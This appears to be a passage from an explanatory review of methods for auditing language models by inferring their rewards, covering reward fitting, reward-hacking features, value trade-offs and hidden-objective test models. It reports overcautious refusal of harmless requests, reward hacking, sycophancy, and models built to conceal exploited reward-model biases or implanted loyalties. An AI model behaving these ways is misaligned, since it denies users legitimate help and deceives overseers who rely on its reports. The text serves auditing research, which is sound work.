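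The best fitted rewards classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. They were slightly more accurate than the known reward, which is odd because a perfect copy of a classifier would also copy its mistakes. Human labels used in the fitting probably explain the difference. The training pairs appear to have come from 1,500 comments already labelled toxic or non-toxic, which were used in place of output from an untrained model and a perfectly trained one. A reward fitted to such pairs reflects what the labellers considered toxic, whether or not the language model learned to avoid it.

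RLHF had barely made the larger model less toxic. On a standard set of prompts, the share of toxic continuations fell only from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent, so the model's answers would have contained little evidence of the reward. When the researchers fitted rewards to the output of models that RLHF had failed to change, accuracy for the smaller model was 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such failures to diagnose poor RLHF. That seems reasonable, although an auditor who saw only the failure could not tell whether the training had been ineffective or had changed something the features don't capture.

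A smaller demonstration did use text generated by the models. A model completed sentences such as "The neighbour is…" with an adjective, and RLHF eliminated the toxic adjectives the model had used before. The fitted reward's ranking of the completions had a correlation of 0.40 with the true ranking.

A fitted reward with high overall accuracy can also make mostly one kind of error. In a closer analysis of the 70-million-parameter model, the fitted reward recognised 99.2 per cent of non-toxic test comments but only 50 per cent of toxic ones. With equal numbers of each, accuracy would be about 75 per cent, so the 84 per cent must come from a different cut-off or stage of the fitting. The reward was still useful for training. A fresh copy of the smaller model trained on a good fitted reward produced toxic continuations 6.2 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent for the model trained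 on the original reward and 12.4 per cent before RLHF.

### Is ambiguity a strength?

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the fitted reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these rewards classified comments about equally well but scored them differently. Some penalised toxic comments heavily, while others gave large rewards to non-toxic ones. The researchers call this ambiguity "a strength" because the rewards might reflect different human preferences, and a developer could choose among or combine them.

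This is a problem for an audit, because an auditor who wants to know which reward the developer used has no way to choose among the eight, though a developer looking for a reward to train on may welcome the choice. One classifier trained the model, so the eight rewards are stages in fitting a single set of data, not the views of eight groups of people. Some differences between them may be meaningless, since adding the same number of points to every answer would not change the training. Others could matter a great deal, for example if two rewards scored sarcasm differently and the data contained none.

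### The Alignment Auditor

Several of the same researchers later tried to measure this ambiguity. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian IRL to estimate a probability distribution over rewards. Each reward is again a weighted sum of features, R(y) = θ·φ(y), and every weight starts with a bell-curve prior centred on zero. The method treats the trained model's answer as preferred to the original model's answer, and uses the same choice rule as RLHF. It divides the pairs of answers into five equal rounds, and the distribution after each round (the posterior) becomes the prior for the next.

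When Meta's Llama models were trained on a toxicity reward, the fitted reward scored the trained model's answer above the original model's in 75 per cent of pairs for the model with 1 billion parameters and 77 per cent for the one with 8 billion. For a helpfulness reward, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Even the true reward would not reach 100 per cent, because the original model sometimes writes the better answer, so 73 per cent is hard to judge without the true reward's own figure.

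Bou and colleagues then trained fresh models on the average toxicity reward from each round. The first-round reward led to reward hacking. Given a prompt full of swearing, one model replied only "Edit. And", which contains no toxic words but makes no sense. Rewards from the second round onwards led to fluent answers and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

The researchers attribute the improvement to a narrower posterior. However, they trained the models only on the posterior's average weights, so its width had no direct effect on the training. The average itself must have improved. In later rounds, it was based on more pairs and more fitting.

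### What a narrow posterior means

To show that the five rounds reduce ambiguity, Bou and colleagues compared them with a single round. They measured the width of the posterior by its log-determinant, which is lower when the posterior is narrower. The log-determinant was −196 after one round and −897 after five, although accuracy was almost the same (76.0 and 75.2 per cent).

If both versions used the same data, exact Bayesian updating could not produce this gap, because multiplying the prior by the probability of each observation gives the same result in one batch or five. The gap must come from the approximation, or from the single round having used fewer pairs. Bou and colleagues don't explain it. Their program takes 3,000 optimisation steps in each round, so the five-round version had 15,000 steps to narrow the distribution. Running the single round for 15,000 steps on all the data would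 show how much of the gap remains.

The approximation can also make the posterior too narrow, because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose that swear words and capital letters always appear together in the data. The data can then determine the sum of their two weights but not each weight separately. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the data fix the sum to within about 0.1, the correct standard deviation for each weight is still about 0.71. The approximation gives about 0.10, which is seven times too small. This would overstate the evidence that the model had learned to avoid swear words in particular, when it might have learned to avoid capital letters.

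Even an exact posterior describes certainty only within the assumed statistical model. If a language model's true reward combines features in a way that no weighted sum can express, more answers will narrow the posterior around the wrong reward. Similarly, more days of data could not correct an observer who had left the school out of the driver's reward. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the linear form is restrictive and that the method depends on the quality of the features.

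They also tested whether they could use the posterior to detect unfamiliar texts. The uncertainty about a text's reward correlated at 0.989 with the text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the formula for the reward's variance, Σ σᵢ²φᵢ², where σᵢ is the uncertainty about weight i and φᵢ is the text's value for feature i. The researchers had centered each feature at zero, so the variance grows automatically as a text moves away from the average.

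A more practical test added irrelevant keywords to some prompts. Ranking texts by the uncertainty placed an affected text above an unaffected one about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 55 to 58 per cent for a toxicity detector. The uncertainty could therefore be useful for finding odd inputs. However, a toxicity detector ought to ignore irrelevant keywords, so another method for spotting unusual text would have been a fairer comparison.

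### Finding the features behind reward hacking

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. For each prompt, the network receives one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score. They tested this on five copies of Llama-2-7B, each trained with a different existing reward model.

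The five fitted rewards ranked answers much as the true reward did, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89. When the researchers trained fresh models on the fitted rewards, GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of the original trained models 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no preference. Direct preference optimisation, which fits no separate reward, copied the trained model slightly better (49.6 per cent, compared with an average of 48.1 for the fitted rewards), so a fitted reward is not needed if the only aim is to reproduce the behaviour.

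The method is meant here to show which features the training favoured. PARED could do this by listing eight weights, but a neural network has no such list. Beigi and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature then adds or subtracts a definite amount, and people can inspect the sum that makes up the score.

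The method looks for the features responsible for reward hacking by comparing known examples of hacking with ordinary answers. Suppose a feature for unnecessary caveats usually adds 0.2 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but adds 0.5 in the hacked examples. That is three standard deviations above normal, and the method flags anything above two. Suppose a feature for relevance usually adds 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and adds 1.2 in the hacked examples. That is 0.4 standard deviations above normal, so the method keeps the feature.

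In a test where models had learned to write needlessly long answers, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into groups such as padding and restatement. In a test with overcautious models, it flagged 19, including some for stock refusal phrases. GPT-4o labeled each feature based on the passages that activated it most strongly. But these passages came only from the hacked examples, so a feature that is also active in many good answers could still get a label like "padding".

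Beigi and colleagues state that the method identifies hacking features with more than 90 per cent precision, but their detailed results use other measures. The flagged features ranked a hacked answer above a clean one 86 to 91 per cent of the time, and the average precision across all cut-offs was 78 to 84 per cent. Precision may exceed 90 per cent at a strict cut-off, but the method would then miss more hacked answers. The method did clearly better than simple rules, such as measuring length, which reached 79 per cent on the long answers and less elsewhere.

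The best evidence that the flagged features matter is that penalising them changed the model's behaviour. When the researchers retrained the overcautious model with a penalty on those features, its refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while its refusal rate for harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. This experiment comes close to the test of a faithful explanation in the example of the delivery robot and the flower bed.

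However, the method needs about 100 to 500 examples of hacking to start from. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use for kinds of hacking nobody has anticipated. For example, someone who can supply several hundred needlessly long answers already knows that the model writes them. IR3 can then show which features of the reward are associated with the problem and help to remove them, so it is more useful for fixing known problems than for finding new ones.

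### How models balance honesty and kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use a psychological model of polite speech, an approach that requires neither a known reward nor an earlier version of the language model. In each scenario, someone asks what a speaker thought of their cake, poem or presentation. The language model is told the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies, such as "terrible" or "not amazing".

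The psychological model assumes that a speaker weighs giving accurate information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to be a certain kind of person. It uses the Boltzmann rule, so fitting the weights to a language model's choices is a form of IRL with a short list of features.

For example, suppose a speaker is describing a one-star cake, and we ignore the concern for appearances. Suppose also that a listener who hears "terrible" thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the speaker's opinion is one star, and expects 1.2 stars on average. After "not amazing", the figures are 30 per cent and 2.5 stars. In the model, information is the logarithm of the probability, and kindness is the expected number of stars. "Terrible" therefore scores ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98, higher on information and 1.3 lower on kindness. A speaker who usually says "not amazing" must give kindness at least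 three quarters of the weight of information.

Murthy and colleagues applied this to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in early 2025. On a scale from 0 (appearing kind) to 1 (appearing informative), versions that reasoned before answering scored about 0.2 higher than versions that didn't. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the inferred weights in the expected direction, and by more than the same instructions shift people's.

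The researchers also suggest that sycophancy would show up as a high weight on seeming kind and low weights on being informative and actually being kind. They found this pattern when they told the models to make someone feel good. This shows that the instruction works, but they have not yet tried the method on models trained to be sycophantic.

They then tracked the weights while training two open models, Qwen and Llama, on two sets of feedback. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The starting model mattered more than the feedback, and Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama throughout. Their makers had already instruction-trained both models, so the difference between the models may not come from the text they first learned from.

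These weights are easy to interpret because psychologists chose the list of motives in advance. A motive that isn't on the list, such as avoiding complaints, would appear as a mixture of the three that are. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals may describe language models better. On held-out choices, the fitted weights gave a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, which are a weak baseline. The method also applies only to choices among a few polite phrases, and early attempts to extend it to free text ran into technical problems.

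### Models trained on many objectives

Developers train leading models in several stages, with different rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness, correct code and much else. If each stage starts from the result of the previous one and follows the formula above, comparing the first model with the last gives

log(P_last / P_first) = R₁/k₁ + R₂/k₂ + … + a constant for each prompt

This is a sum whose parts can't be recovered from the answers alone. Suppose one stage makes confident answers four times as likely relative to cautious ones, and a later stage makes them a quarter as likely. The comparison would show no change, even though both stages changed how confidently the model answers. A company that saved a copy of the model after each stage could compare consecutive copies to isolate each stage's effect, but outsiders usually have access only to the finished model.

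Comparing two versions of a model also reveals nothing about what they share. If Qwen's preference for information predates the feedback training, a reward fitted to the change during that training would leave it out. This matters if the starting model has the larger influence, as Murthy and colleagues found.

The method can also miss a trained goal if the prompts don't bring it out. The toxicity studies used prompts that tend to bring out toxic language, because the researchers knew what they were looking for. If a developer had trained a model to write faulty code for one customer, the model's answers to ordinary prompts could look exactly like those it gave before that training. A reward fitted to those answers would not reflect the goal, however well it predicted them.

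Joselowitz, Bou, Beigi and their colleagues all knew in advance what their models had been trained to pursue, so a blind test would be more demanding. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it without knowing what the objective was. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a version of this model for testing auditing methods. It exploits biases in reward models and conceals that it does so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) then released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as hidden loyalties, that they don't admit to when asked. Researchers could fit rewards to some of these models without knowing what was implanted, then check whether the rewards pointed to it.

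### From a description to a goal

Even a reward that predicts every answer may not be something the model pursues. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of small mazes and asked it to reach a goal one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it.

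An IRL algorithm would explain these detours by giving the key a positive reward. The model may instead have expected a door, or it may have learned from text about games that characters walk towards keys. All three explanations fit the runs, but they predict different behavior if, say, the model were told in the instructions that the key was useless.

Armstrong and Mindermann noted that reading a poker player's code might reveal a motive that the play could not. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar by training small programs, called probes, to decode the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and found that the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Such a map can help explain a wrong move. If it shows the goal on the left when the goal is really on the right, a step to the left is a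 mistake about the maze rather than evidence of a different goal. But the researchers had stated the goal in the prompt, and finding an unstated goal is harder. The model also doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can decode.

Knowing the goal would still not be enough to predict what a model will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that is known to choose whichever treatment works more often. Under ordinary conditions, treatment A works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment B for 40 per cent, and the AI has learned this correctly. Its beliefs about why the treatments work could take either of two forms, which fit everything anyone has observed. The patients then start taking a second drug that controls their blood pressure:

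| | A works for | B works for | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions, either set of beliefs | 60% | 40% | A |
| With the second drug, first set of beliefs | 80% | 20% | A |
| With the second drug, second set of beliefs | 40% | 80% | B |

Even an auditor who had recovered the AI's reward perfectly would not know which treatment it would give these patients. Bellot and colleagues derive limits on what an auditor can infer from an AI's behaviour about its choices in new conditions. The behaviour sometimes rules out certain choices, but in this example it rules out neither treatment.

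Observers can start from a reasonable guess about an animal's motives, such as food and safety, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that they have no such starting point for language models. If a person praises a cake but doesn't eat it, the uneaten cake is evidence about the praise. A chatbot's words are its only actions, so observers have no other behavior to check them against. Software agents also edit files and run programs, which observers can compare with what the agents say.

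In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that more evidence of either kind would settle the matter. Their example is a mouse that runs towards cheese. Its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger, and each of these can be specified in ever finer detail. The same problem applies to probes, because somebody has to decide which goal to look for. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

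The detoxified models, for example, were rewarded for text that a classifier scored as non-toxic, so "avoid toxic language" and "avoid what the classifier detects" describe their training almost equally well. An auditor can test which description predicts a model's behaviour without deciding which is its real goal. Misspelled insults that the classifier misses would distinguish the two, because a model that had learned only to avoid what the classifier detects would have no reason to avoid them.
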